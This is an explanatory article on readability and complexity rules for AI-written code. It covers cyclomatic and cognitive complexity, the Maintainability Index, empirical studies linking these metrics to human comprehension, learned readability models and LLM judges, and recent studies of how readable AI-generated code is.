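# Readability, complexity and style constraints on AI-generated code

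## What are readability rules, and why apply them to code that AI writes?

Readability rules constrain how source code, the text of a program, is written rather than what the program does. They govern how long a function (a named block of instructions) may be, how deeply conditions may be nested, how variables may be named, and which features of the programming language are off limits. Software teams adopted such rules long before AI wrote any code, because programmers spend most of their time on existing code. *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2023) cites two studies which found that developers spend 58% and 70% of their time comprehending code, and about 5% editing it.

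The author of that existing code is now often a language model. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic, the company that makes it. That figure comes from an amended version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must file before selling shares to the public, as quoted by Europa Press in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company's average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An AI company is an extreme case, but the practice has spread well beyond it. Anthropic reports elsewhere that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, has more than doubled since late 2025.

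In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) describe human attention as the bottleneck and estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. One response is to make the AI follow the rules that teams wrote for human programmers, in the hope that what people do read will take less effort.

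### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes a coding agent when other software lets it act on files and see the results. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

Suppose a person asks an agent to make a web shop reject orders that have no delivery address. The harness sends the model the request, the project's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a call to open a file, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the model's input. The harness then carries out the model's next calls, first to edit the code and then to run the project's tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the model's input and the model edits again. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches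 a limit on time or money. In many teams, a person then reviews the change before it goes into the shared code.

Rules can apply before or after the agent writes code. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* calls anything that steers the agent beforehand a "guide", such as a text file of coding conventions, and anything that checks the result a "sensor", such as a test. With only guides, an agent never finds out whether it followed them. Sensors let it fix its mistakes, but without guides it keeps making the same ones.

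The typical sensor for a readability rule is a linter, or static analyser, a program that checks source code without running it. A linter parses the code into a tree that records its structure (this function contains this loop, which contains this condition). It compares each part of the tree with a list of rules and prints a message for every violation, giving the file, the line and the rule. For example, it might report that line 41 sets a variable that no later line uses. The check takes milliseconds to seconds and gives the same result for the same code, so an agent can run it after each edit. Teams can add repair instructions for the agent to the messages, and can refuse to merge any change that fails the check.

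### The families of rules

A complexity limit, or complexity budget, sets a maximum for a score that a tool computes from the code. For example, a team might allow no function to score above 10.

Lint rules forbid patterns that tend to cause trouble, such as catching an error and then ignoring it. Formatting rules set indentation, line length and the placement of brackets. Programmers rarely follow them by hand any more, since a formatter can rewrite the whole file to match.

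Naming and comment conventions are harder to enforce. A linter can check that every function name starts with a lower-case letter, or that every function has a comment above it, but it can't check whether the name describes what the function does or whether the comment is true.

With static types, the programmer declares what kind of value each variable holds, or the language infers it, and a type checker rejects the program before it runs if, say, a line passes text to a function that expects a number. The declarations also serve as documentation. A restricted subset goes further and removes features from the language, usually ones that are risky or prevent automatic analysis, such as direct access to memory.

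Layout and good names matter to a reader, but in most languages they don't affect how the compiler translates source code into instructions for the machine. Types and language subsets also help programs that check code, so they are useful even when no person reads it.

### Readability and understandability

People use "readability" and "understandability" interchangeably, which causes much confusion in the research. In rating studies, readability is how easy people judge code to be. Researchers show them a snippet and ask for a score, often from 1 to 5. Understandability is how well people cope with the code when given a task, such as working out what a snippet prints for a given input or finding a bug. Researchers measure it by recording the time taken and the errors made. Published work does not always label the two this way. Feitelson points out that a "readability" model by Buse and Weimer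 captures perceived understandability, because that is what the evaluators had to rate.

Understanding of code can be measured by speed and by accuracy, and the two measures can give different rankings. Feitelson recounts an experiment in which 220 professional developers read snippets that checked whether a number fell within one of several ranges. With nested if statements, developers took an average of 16.7 seconds and got 17.5% of answers wrong. With one long combined condition, they took 23.5 seconds but got only 8.2% wrong. Which version is easier to understand depends on whether slow reading or mistakes do more harm.

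A program computes a metric's score from the text without a reader taking part, so the score can differ from readers' judgments. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, give the example of a very compact function that finds the day of the week and hides its table of month offsets inside a string of characters. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible mark, but four established readability models, which are programs meant to predict such ratings, placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles for readability. This is only one unusual function, so experiments are needed to judge how good the metrics are in general.

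### Cyclomatic complexity

The oldest of the three main metrics began as a tool for testing. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) objected to limiting programs by length alone (by McCabe's account, IBM used a limit of 50 lines and TRW two pages). A 50-line program made of 25 consecutive if-statements would pass such a limit, but because each if-statement can go two ways, the program has 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) possible paths, and nobody will test more than a small fraction of them.

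McCabe's alternative treats the program as a graph. Each block of instructions that runs straight through is a node, and each possible jump from one block to another is an edge. With *e* edges, *n* nodes and *p* separate parts (one, for a single function), the cyclomatic complexity is

v = e − n + 2p

The result is the number of linearly independent paths, a basic set of routes that can be combined to make all the others. For ordinary code, you can get the same number without drawing the graph by counting the function's decision points and adding one, so the program with 25 ifs scores 26. McCabe suggested that functions scoring above 10 may need simplifying so that they don't become hard to test, and many teams' rules still use that number.

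Here is a function that counts overdue invoices. It has a loop that contains an if, which contains another if.

```python
def count_overdue(invoices, today):
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if not invoice.paid:
            if invoice.due < today:
                total += 1
    return total
```

There are three decision points, so the cyclomatic complexity is 3 + 1 = 4. The graph gives the same result: it has eight jumps and six blocks, and 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. We can compare this function with one that has three ifs in a row.

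```python
def check(order):
    if order.address is None:
        report("no address")
    if order.total == 0:
        report("nothing to pay")
    if order.stock < 1:
        report("out of stock")
```

It also scores 4, because cyclomatic complexity doesn't measure how much a reader has to keep in mind. A reader of the second function can forget each `if` after dealing with it, but a reader of the first has to remember the loop and the outer condition to know when the innermost line runs.

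What counts as a decision is also open to dispute. McCabe counted each condition in a combined test separately, and counted a case statement (a list of alternatives chosen by one value) with N branches as N − 1 decisions. Later researchers proposed counting early exits and error handling as well, or giving loops more weight than ifs. Two tools that report "cyclomatic complexity" may therefore give different numbers for the same function.

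### Cognitive complexity

Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, designed a metric that accounts for nesting. Campbell argues in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* that cyclomatic complexity is good for estimating how many tests a function needs but bad for estimating how hard it is to follow. Sonar's replacement adds to the score wherever something breaks the top-to-bottom, left-to-right flow of the code, and adds more when such breaks sit inside one another. Shorthand that readably condenses several lines into one doesn't add to the score.

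For the basic control structures the arithmetic is simple. A loop or an if costs 1, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it:

cost of one structure = 1 + its nesting depth

The invoice function now scores 6 instead of 4, because the loop adds 1, the if inside it adds 2 and the innermost if adds 3. The function with three ifs in a row goes from 4 to 3, because each if sits at depth zero and adds only 1.

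Campbell gives a starker example with two methods. One adds up prime numbers using two nested loops, an if and a jump back to the outer loop, and the other turns a number into a word using a case statement. Campbell gives both a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but the first has a cognitive complexity of 7 and the second only 1, because cognitive complexity adds one point for a whole case statement, however many branches it has. (McCabe's N − 1 rule would give the second method a cyclomatic complexity of 3, a small example of the counting disputes.) Cognitive complexity also doesn't start each function at 1, so a class of trivial functions scores zero and a high total means the class contains real logic.

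Campbell writes that Sonar expected people to try to improve any score it published, and that it chose the rules so that lowering the score would lead to cleaner code. The weights are a design decision, and nothing in the definition shows that an `if` nested two levels down takes a reader three times the effort of one at the top level.

### The Maintainability Index

The third metric folds several others into one number, on which higher is better. In its common form it is

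MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln(LOC)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, LOC is lines of code and ln is the natural logarithm. V is the Halstead volume, a measure of size that Maurice Halstead devised in the 1970s. To compute it, a tool counts all the operators (such as + or "if") and operands (names and values) in the code, then multiplies that count by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ones.

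By one reasonable count, the invoice function has 32 operators and operands, 21 of them different, so V is about 141. With seven lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 4, its index is roughly 113. The index depends mostly on length. Doubling the lines would lower it by 11 points, while doubling the cyclomatic complexity from 4 to 8 would lower it by less than one.

Some tools add a bonus for comments. Micro Focus' *Absolute Complexity*, the documentation of a commercial analysis product, gives the extra term as

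+ 50 sin(√(2.46 × comment lines ÷ source lines))

If a tenth of the lines are comments, the comment term adds about 24 points, twice what the function would lose by doubling in length. The term depends only on how many comment lines there are, so a useless comment raises the index as much as a helpful one. Versions also differ in how they calculate the rest of the index. One uses base-2 logarithms throughout, which would drop the invoice function from 113 to under 88 before any comment bonus, and others rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. Comparing indexes from different tools therefore means little.

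### Does anyone still need to read the code?

All these rules rest on the assumption that somebody will read the code. People who work with coding agents disagree about whether anyone will, and this affects which rules are worth keeping.

Some hold that people must be able to read any code they answer for. According to *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, a human developer knows that "our name is on the commit" (a commit is a recorded change to the code), while an agent has no such accountability and no distaste for a 300-line function. The article says automatic checks reliably catch structural faults like duplicated code or excessive complexity. Neither these checks nor AI reviewers reliably catch a misdiagnosed problem, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction, which are among the more serious mistakes, so a person still has to review the code. Wang and Barr also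 expect laws and regulations to require human auditing of deployed software for the foreseeable future. This position is hard to sustain when there is a lot of code, because writing it more clearly makes each line easier to read but doesn't reduce the number of lines.

Others expect source code to go the way of assembly language, in which people once wrote whole programs. Compilers now produce the machine instructions, and hardly anyone reads them. If the same happens to source code, people should put their effort into specifications that state what the program must do and tests that check whether it does. On this view, the growth in output is a reason to stop relying on reading, because reading will fail as a safeguard when there is more code than people can read carefully.

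Critics of the comparison with compilers point out that a compiler follows the defined meaning of the source text, while a model given the same request twice may write two different programs. Tests are a weak point as well, because teams that give their agents a lot of freedom often let the AI write the tests too, and *Harness engineering for coding agent users* argues that this is not good enough yet. *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) objects to the most radical version of the idea, in which models skip programming languages and write machine code directly. It argues that this would sacrifice human readability along with portability between machines, protection against whole classes of security holes and the possibility of automatic checking. The essay favours languages for AI with as many built-in guardrails as possible, even ones that people would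 find inconvenient. This argument supports types and restricted language subsets even if nobody ever reads the code, but it gives no comparable support to rules about layout.

Readable code may also help AI agents, which maintain code as well as write it. An agent that opens a project often has no record of the session that produced it except the files themselves. Wang and Barr argue that readable code tends to be more compact and less distracting within a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. They offer this as a reason to measure readability, but their experiments compare readability scores with human ratings and with deliberately worsened code, so they don't establish how much agents benefit. People and agents may also need different rules. A limit on nesting could plausibly help both, but requiring a comment above every function uses up some of the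 space that an agent has for the code itself.

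## Do complexity and readability metrics predict human understanding?

A limit on complexity helps reviewers only if code that scores lower is also easier to understand. Researchers have tested this by giving people code with known scores and measuring how well they understand it. Most report the result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means the two measures always rise together, 0 means they show no common trend, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring the correlation gives roughly the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves about three quarters unexplained.

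### How researchers measure understanding

Experiments can only measure understanding indirectly. Many measure how quickly or accurately people work out what a snippet prints, fill in missing parts of it or fix a bug. Others collect ratings, and a few record brain activity or eye movements.

Measures of understanding such as time and accuracy often give different results. One reason is that careful people make up for hard code by spending longer on it, so the difficulty shows in their times but not in their answers. Difficulty can also cause more errors without adding time. In the experiment with 220 professional developers that Feitelson recounts, participants also had to list the values that a loop counter would take. The standard loop, which counts from 0 up to but not including *n*, took about 17 seconds, and around 10% got it wrong. A loop that started at 1 and stopped one step early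 took about as long, yet more than half got it wrong. Feitelson attributes the errors to many participants seeing the start of a familiar loop and assuming the rest. Loops that counted down took about four seconds longer and produced more errors than their upward equivalents, although all these loops have the same cyclomatic complexity.

How well a metric predicts understanding also depends on the task used to measure it. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) describes a study of exam answers from an introductory Java course. Cyclomatic complexity correlated with how well students traced a program by hand to find its output, but not with how well they explained its purpose in plain English.

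Ratings record how readable people think code is, which can differ from how well they understand it. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, give the example of four lines that fetch a browser cookie and attach it to a web request. The lines are short and the names are sensible, so both a developer and the published readability models would rate them as readable. But a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might fail, return nothing or change something elsewhere.

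Eye tracking shows how readers divide their attention within a function, which can't be seen from the total time alone. Feitelson describes an eye-tracking study in which 20 students read functions written with or without repeated structures. One function replaced each pixel of an image with the median of its neighbourhood. The repetitive version, which checked for each neighbour in turn, had 49 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 18, while the other version had 33 lines and a complexity of 13. Cyclomatic complexity counts every repeat in full, although earlier researchers had observed that repetitive code is easier to understand than its score implies.

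### What complexity scores predict

The most favourable evidence for a complexity metric comes from Muñoz Barón and colleagues, who tested cognitive complexity on data from earlier experiments. Starting from 7,068 papers, they found ten usable datasets with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets. They averaged each snippet's results across its readers, correlated these averages with cognitive complexity, and pooled the correlations across studies. If the metric works, it should correlate positively with the time readers took and negatively with correct answers and ratings of how easy the code was.

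| What the studies measured | Studies | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

Snippets with higher cognitive complexity took people longer, and the score accounts for about 29% of the variation in time, which is good by the standards of this field. For correct answers, the studies found correlations in opposite directions, and the pooled correlation is close to zero. The combined measure multiplies relative time by relative error. The score correlates with it less strongly than with time alone. On this evidence, a high score indicates that a function will take longer to read, but is little help in predicting whether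 readers will misunderstand it.

Two features of the data make even the 0.54 less useful to a team that sets limits. Most of the snippets were simple, and only three of the ten datasets contained any snippet with a cognitive complexity above 10, so the analysis provides little evidence about the long, tangled functions that limits are meant to catch. The averaging also removes most of the differences between readers, so the score will usually predict one reviewer's time less well than a group's average time.

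The brain-imaging data came from Peitek and colleagues, who used fMRI to track brain activity in 16 students as they worked out the output of 12 Java snippets. Activity in some brain regions drops when people concentrate, and the researchers used the size of the drop as their measure of concentration. Cognitive complexity showed no overall relation to it. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that, in the original analysis, students concentrated harder on snippets with higher Halstead scores but less on those with higher cyclomatic complexity, the reverse of what that metric implies. Peitek and colleagues warned that their sample was small and that they had not chosen the snippets to test metrics. The results don't support cognitive or cyclomatic complexity, but 12 snippets are too few to refute either metric.

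Scalabrino and colleagues ran a broader test on real methods (functions that belong to a class). They showed 63 developers up to eight methods each and asked whether they understood each one. Developers who said yes had to answer three questions to check their understanding. The researchers also recorded the time. They compared the resulting 444 evaluations with 121 metrics, of which 105 described the code, including cyclomatic complexity and lines of code, 11 described the documentation, and 5 described the developer's experience.

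None of the 121 metrics correlated significantly with either perceived or actual understanding. Muñoz Barón and colleagues note that only one had even a weak correlation with time (0.11), and that the strongest correlation with ratings was −0.13. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed an earlier version of the data and found that a combination of metrics could partly separate methods that developers understood from those they didn't. But on the full dataset, Scalabrino and colleagues judged the combined models too inaccurate for practical use.

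Cognitive complexity was not among the 121 metrics, so this result doesn't directly contradict the meta-analysis. Still, the gap between 0.54 and nearly zero is large, probably partly because the code was different. Short snippets written for an experiment can isolate one difficulty, while real methods mix many, such as unfamiliar libraries and obscure names.

### The confound with code size

Longer functions usually contain more decisions and take longer to read, so a complexity metric can correlate with reading time simply because both increase with length. Feitelson cites several studies that found a very strong correlation between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code. Defenders of the metric reply that the correlation comes from adding up large amounts of code, and that individual functions of similar length vary widely in complexity.

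Wang and Barr tested how well length alone predicts readability by counting the statements and declarations in 1,100 human-rated pieces of code from six datasets. The count had an average correlation of −0.36 with the ratings, and nearly −0.6 in two of the datasets. The average is at least as strong as the −0.29 that Muñoz Barón and colleagues found for cognitive complexity, although the two figures come mostly from different code. Their meta-analysis didn't adjust for length, so length may also explain an unknown part of its 0.54 correlation with comprehension time.

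Structure affects how hard code is to understand, apart from its length, but harder code sometimes gets a lower complexity score. In the range-checking experiment described earlier, developers took an average of 16.7 seconds to understand the nested ifs. A version that used a loop and calculated the ends of each range from the loop counter took them 46.6 seconds, and they made nearly twice as many errors. In the examples that Feitelson prints, however, the loop version is shorter, at 7 lines compared with 13, and scores 3 rather than 10 under the basic rule for cognitive complexity. The metric doesn't count the mental arithmetic that the loop requires.

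As a first estimate, Feitelson suggests giving loops twice the weight of ifs, and adds that many more experiments would be needed to settle the matter. Experiments are a better basis for a metric than intuition, but each weight would need its own experiment.

### Differences between readers

Fixing bugs is closer to a reviewer's real work than predicting what a snippet prints. Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023), in *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*, gave three Master's students a total of 32 faulty methods from two open-source Java projects. Correcting a fault was trivial once a student had found it, so the time to fix it mostly reflected how long the student took to understand the method. The students had no time limit and eventually fixed every fault.

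The researchers then trained models to predict repair time from code metrics. The predictions were off by about 30% on average, or nine minutes on a half-hour repair. The metrics had some predictive value, but cognitive complexity was not substantially better than older measures such as lines of code.

In *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with seven Bachelor's students in Cyprus. They used the same code, which was much harder than most of the snippets in the meta-analysis, with an average cognitive complexity of 16.5. This time they found no correlation between any metric and repair time. Their two best models were off by 42% and 48%, even though the calculation left out every task a student had failed.

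The students' results varied greatly. On eight of the tasks that several students attempted, only one student succeeded. When more than one succeeded, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest. Kapitsaki and colleagues conclude that the reader's skill affects understanding much more than the code's structure does, and that the effect of structure is visible only when the readers are alike. The three students in the original study had similar training and experience, while those in Cyprus had taken different courses.

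The replication can't rule out an effect of structure, because its samples had only three and seven people and the students in Cyprus reported their own times. But it shows how easily differences between people can hide such an effect. This fits Feitelson's argument, made on other grounds, that difficulty depends on both the code and its reader. Programmers who learned on Python are used to its one-line notation for building a list, which hides a loop, while those from more explicit languages find it difficult. One developer may also misread a variable name that another chose with care. Feitelson concludes that a comprehensive complexity metric may be impossible.

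The argument rules out a universal scale, but findings can still hold for most readers, as with the loop that more than half of the professionals got wrong. A team can still use a complexity score to choose which functions to look at first. It has much less reason to treat a fixed limit, such as 10, as the point where code becomes hard, because that point differs between reviewers.

### Models that learn from ratings

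Researchers can derive the weights in a readability metric from people's ratings instead of choosing them by intuition. Buse and Weimer, the first to do this, had 120 people, mainly computer science students, rate the readability of 100 short Java snippets from 1 to 5. They then trained a model on these ratings, using features such as line length and the number of identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on).

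Posnett and colleagues later did better on the same snippets with only three measurements: Halstead volume (V), number of lines (L) and the entropy of the text (H), which is higher when its characters are more varied. The model calculates

z = 8.87 − 0.033V + 0.40L − 1.5H

and turns z into a probability that the code is readable. For a given volume, more lines make the score better. Breaking one long statement over two lines adds 0.40, as much as removing 12 units of volume, because the model rewards code that spreads its content out.

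Dorn added visual features, such as how the colours of highlighted code vary across the screen, and collected ratings of 360 snippets from more than 5,000 people. Scalabrino and colleagues added wording features, such as whether comments and code use the same terms, and Mi and colleagues trained neural networks that learn their own features. These models were trained mostly on human-written code. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) asked Java developers to judge AI-generated code and found that the existing models agreed rather poorly with the developers.

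BTTF, Wang and Barr's model from October 2026, returns to a simple weighted sum but uses language models to measure some of its 11 features. Each feature lowers the score as it rises. Four come directly from the text: operators per line, comparisons per line, the length of the longest line, and the ratio of compound expressions to plainly stated values. Two others use an embedding model, which turns pieces of code into lists of numbers so that related pieces are close together. One counts the distinct groups that the calculations and control structures form, and the other measures how widely the names vary in meaning.

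The remaining five features depend on surprisal. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The surprisal of the token that really comes next is

s = −log₂ p(token | earlier text)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. The hypothesis is that human readers may pause at tokens to which a language model assigns a low probability. Wang and Barr varied the name of one variable and kept the code before it fixed. Names that suited the context had the lowest surprisal, followed by vague, misleading and then scrambled names.

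BTTF measures surprisal at the beginnings of names, in the values that the code assigns to variables, and in the most surprising fifth of the literal values (numbers and text written directly into the code). It also measures how much surprisal varies from one declaration to the next. The last feature compares how predictable short names such as `p` are when the language model is given the previous 32 tokens and when it is given 256. If the longer context makes them much more predictable, a human reader probably also has to remember something from earlier in the code.

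Four older models ranked the day-of-week function with a table hidden inside a string as quite readable. But BTTF gave it a low score, as the developers had, and attributed the problem to the odd string and the unusual assignment. Counts of lines and operators miss both because the function is short.

Wang and Barr tested BTTF more widely by training it on five of their six datasets and having it rank the code in the sixth, repeating this for each dataset in turn. The table gives the correlations with people's ratings, and its last column covers the AI-written Java from Sergeyuk and colleagues' study. Wang and Barr just asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are general-purpose language models, for a score.

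| Method | Average of six datasets | Lowest and highest | AI-written Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of statements | −0.36 | −0.59 to −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Mi (rebuilt) | 0.28 | −0.15 to 0.64 | −0.15 |
| Dorn (rebuilt) | 0.42 | −0.05 to 0.62 | −0.05 |
| Scalabrino | 0.49 | 0.33 to 0.69 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Posnett | 0.53 | 0.32 to 0.75 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.54 | 0.21 to 0.76 | 0.60 |
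| BTTF | 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.87 | 0.54 |

BTTF has the highest average score and the highest worst-case score. A second test, which mixes the datasets, gives it 0.63. The older models tend to do well on data they were trained on and badly elsewhere. For example, Mi's model scores between 0.48 and 0.64 on the three datasets that supplied its training examples, and between −0.15 and 0.17 on the other three.

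BTTF's lead over Posnett's three measurements is smaller than it looks. Its score of 0.87 comes from one of the six datasets, which contains only 17 programs that Wang and Barr had a language model write in deliberately clear or deliberately confusing ways. Without that dataset, BTTF's average falls to 0.59, against 0.53 for Posnett's model. Wang and Barr also used all six datasets to choose the 11 features, so none of the datasets was entirely new to BTTF. Removing the four plain text features lowered the average to 0.48, a bigger drop than removing either of the other feature groups caused.

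A second experiment separates the two models more clearly. Wang and Barr damaged 200 classes from well-maintained Java and Python projects in 13 ways, for example by garbling names, adding dead code or squeezing the layout. BTTF gave the damaged version a lower score 94% of the time in Java and 88% in Python, while Posnett's model did so only 34% and 46% of the time. Wang and Barr assumed, without having people read the damaged code, that each change made it less readable, which is hard to doubt for garbled names. A model can evidently agree fairly well with ratings and still fail to detect obvious damage.

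### Language models as judges

The first large test of a simpler approach, asking language models to rate code readability, gave discouraging results. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the CoReEval benchmark, in which ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated 656 snippets under many prompts and settings, for a total of over 1.4 million ratings. The correlation with human ratings was 0.25 for Java and practically zero for Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. Scalabrino's older model, which works only on Java, reached 0.31 on the Java snippets.

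The LLM judges also overestimated readability. They rated 65% of the snippets readable, while people rated 44% readable. For CUDA snippets, the figures were 49% and 16%.

More elaborate prompts, which gave the judges worked examples or had them simulate a panel of experts, moved their scores further from people's than a plain request did. Another test added criteria that developers had said they cared about. This changed the judges' explanations a great deal, and for ordinary Java code the share that mentioned nesting rose from 12% to 85%. The average distance from human ratings still stayed at about one point on a five-point scale, although it shrank slightly for test code. So a judge's score may not match developers' ratings even when its explanation resembles theirs.

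Newer models are much better judges. When Wang and Barr reused the most accurate type of prompt from CoReEval, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.54. It did better than every other method, including BTTF, on the AI-written Java, but reached only 0.21 on Buse and Weimer's snippets. One of those snippets, which has three statements, has an average human rating of 2.6 out of 5, near the bottom of the set. GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18 out of 20, even though it identified the one-letter variable name, the unexplained numbers and the long final line.

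The same model recognised the damaged version of a class 96% of the time in Java and 93% in Python, slightly more often than BTTF did. Wang and Barr note that this task is easier because the damage is obvious, while unmodified programs differ in subtler ways. An LLM judge may therefore be more reliable at comparing two versions of the same function than at grading unrelated functions. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving AI-generated code, Kadam (2026) warns that the length of a text distorts LLM judges' scores, and that this matters when they rate readability.

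### From ratings to comprehension

All these models and judges aim to match human ratings, which are unreliable. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) shows a snippet that some people rated 5 out of 5 and others rated 1. It also estimates that about 32% of the ratings in Buse and Weimer's dataset and 23% of those in Scalabrino's may be self-contradictory, meaning that one person gave two snippets conflicting scores and nothing in the code explained why. Averaging over 120 raters evens out much of this noise, but averaging over the nine in Scalabrino's dataset evens out less.

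Sergeyuk and colleagues report that individual raters in earlier studies had a correlation of around 0.5 with the average rating. BTTF's 0.64 is impressive by that standard, since it matches the average about as closely as a typical rater does, or more so. The low correlation among raters also means that the average is a poor guide to what one reviewer will think. Vitale and colleagues tried to predict whether a given developer would call a snippet readable, neutral or unreadable. General models were right for 64% of the ratings in one dataset and 47% in the other, and always predicting the majority's opinion would have done only a little better. Showing GPT-4o a few of the developer's own ratings gave worse results than the best general model.

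Predicting readability ratings is not the same as predicting comprehension. The 121 metrics that Scalabrino and colleagues tested included the score from their own readability model and many of the features behind the models of Buse and Weimer, Posnett, and Dorn. These had predicted ratings with some success, but none correlated significantly with whether developers could answer questions about the code. Wang and Barr have tested BTTF only against ratings and deliberately damaged code, so a team cannot infer from BTTF's correlation of 0.64 how quickly or accurately its reviewers would work through the same functions.

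## How readable is the code that AI writes now?

Most studies of AI-written code score it with tools, whose metrics are a weak guide to how well people understand code. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 cover single functions, projects that grow over time, and changes that agents describe as readability improvements. In two, researchers read samples of the code to classify its faults or its purpose. The other three relied on tools. None of the five gave people a task and measured how well they understood the code.

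### Single functions

*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares Python code written by GPT-5, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek-V4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 with functions that people wrote for the same tasks before 2022. The study used 2,735 tasks, 1,000 from open-source projects and 1,735 from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. The researchers scored both versions with their own readability model, trained on Dorn's 360 rated snippets. In testing, its judgments of whether a snippet was readable matched people's 77.5% of the time.

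On average, the AI versions scored slightly higher than the human ones. They won 57% of comparisons on project code and 51% on puzzles, where the human solutions were those with the most votes from other users. GPT-5 won only 42% of its puzzle comparisons. The project functions came without tests, so some of the AI versions that scored well may not have worked.

Two of the researchers then read 1,000 pairs, each containing the highest-scoring AI version and the human one, and recorded what was wrong with the lower-scoring version. The human version scored lower in 733 pairs and the AI version in 267.

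| Fault in the lower-scoring version | Human code (733 pairs) | AI code (267 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing comments | 60 | 10 |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
| Needless complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Poor structure | 24 | 16 |
| Poor names | 22 | 21 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |

People tended to leave out explanations, and the models to write too much. The readers found needless complexity more often in the AI code, even though they examined far fewer AI versions. They also found three faults in AI code that weren't on their original list: calls to unfamiliar libraries with no explanation, several variables doing the same job, and blank lines that didn't separate anything. Since the readers looked for faults only in the version that the scoring model rated lower, the counts leave out any faults in the other version.

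Code with similar scores can therefore cause different problems for a reviewer, but the study doesn't show how much each problem slows people down. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zi, Li and colleagues that found that beginners struggle to understand code written by language models. Beginners also struggle with much human-written code, so that finding alone doesn't show that AI code is harder to understand.

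Instructions made only a modest difference to readability. Ye and colleagues tested Claude 4.6 on 328 short problems, with 16 versions of the prompt for each. Prompts that added a description of the desired style or a list of things to avoid produced code with higher readability scores than a bare request did. The function signature, which gives the function's name and inputs, was the only part whose removal from the full prompt made a significant difference. All the parts of the prompt together explained less than 30% of the variation in scores. Kadam tested four models and found that, when a model had only one attempt, asking for quality increased the number of problems that static analysers found and barely changed complexity.

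Older models wrote functions that look much simpler than human ones. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human functions in Python, Java and C and had models rewrite each one from its description and signature. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and one from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). The AI functions averaged about 7 lines in Python against 13 for the human ones, 8 against 14 in Java, and 11 against 26 in C. Their average cyclomatic complexity was also lower, at 2.5 against 4.0 in Python, 2.2 against 3.7 in Java, and 3.3 against 6.0 in C.

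Length accounts for most of that gap in complexity. Dividing average decision points by average length gives about 24 decisions per 100 lines for human Python and 22 for AI Python, 19 and 16 for Java, and 19 and 20 for C. The AI code also scored 7 to 10 points higher on the Maintainability Index, which gives shorter functions higher scores. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models left out error handling and unusual cases, which would make the code shorter but not better. They could not test whether so many functions worked.

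Improta and colleagues tested whether complex functions trigger more warnings from static analysers, and adjusted statistically for length. In human-written Java, the adjustment reduced the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and the number of warnings from about 0.49 to 0.13. The correlation for the Maintainability Index weakened from −0.51 to −0.01. In this data, the metrics gave a reviewer little information beyond a simple line count.

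The AI code was also more repetitive in form. When the researchers replaced names and values with placeholders, a statistical model could predict the next symbol more easily in AI code than in human code, in all three languages. That regularity might help readers or might lead them to skim.

The extreme brevity seems to be a trait of those models rather than of AI code in general. From the full collection, Improta and colleagues built CQBench, a set of 27,346 tasks. On each task, code from at least two of the models had triggered several warnings, with at least one type in common. They gave 600 of these tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Claude's functions were on average 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C, and they triggered 933 defect warnings, against 947 for the human code. Kadam likewise found that maintainability improves with capability across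 13 current models.

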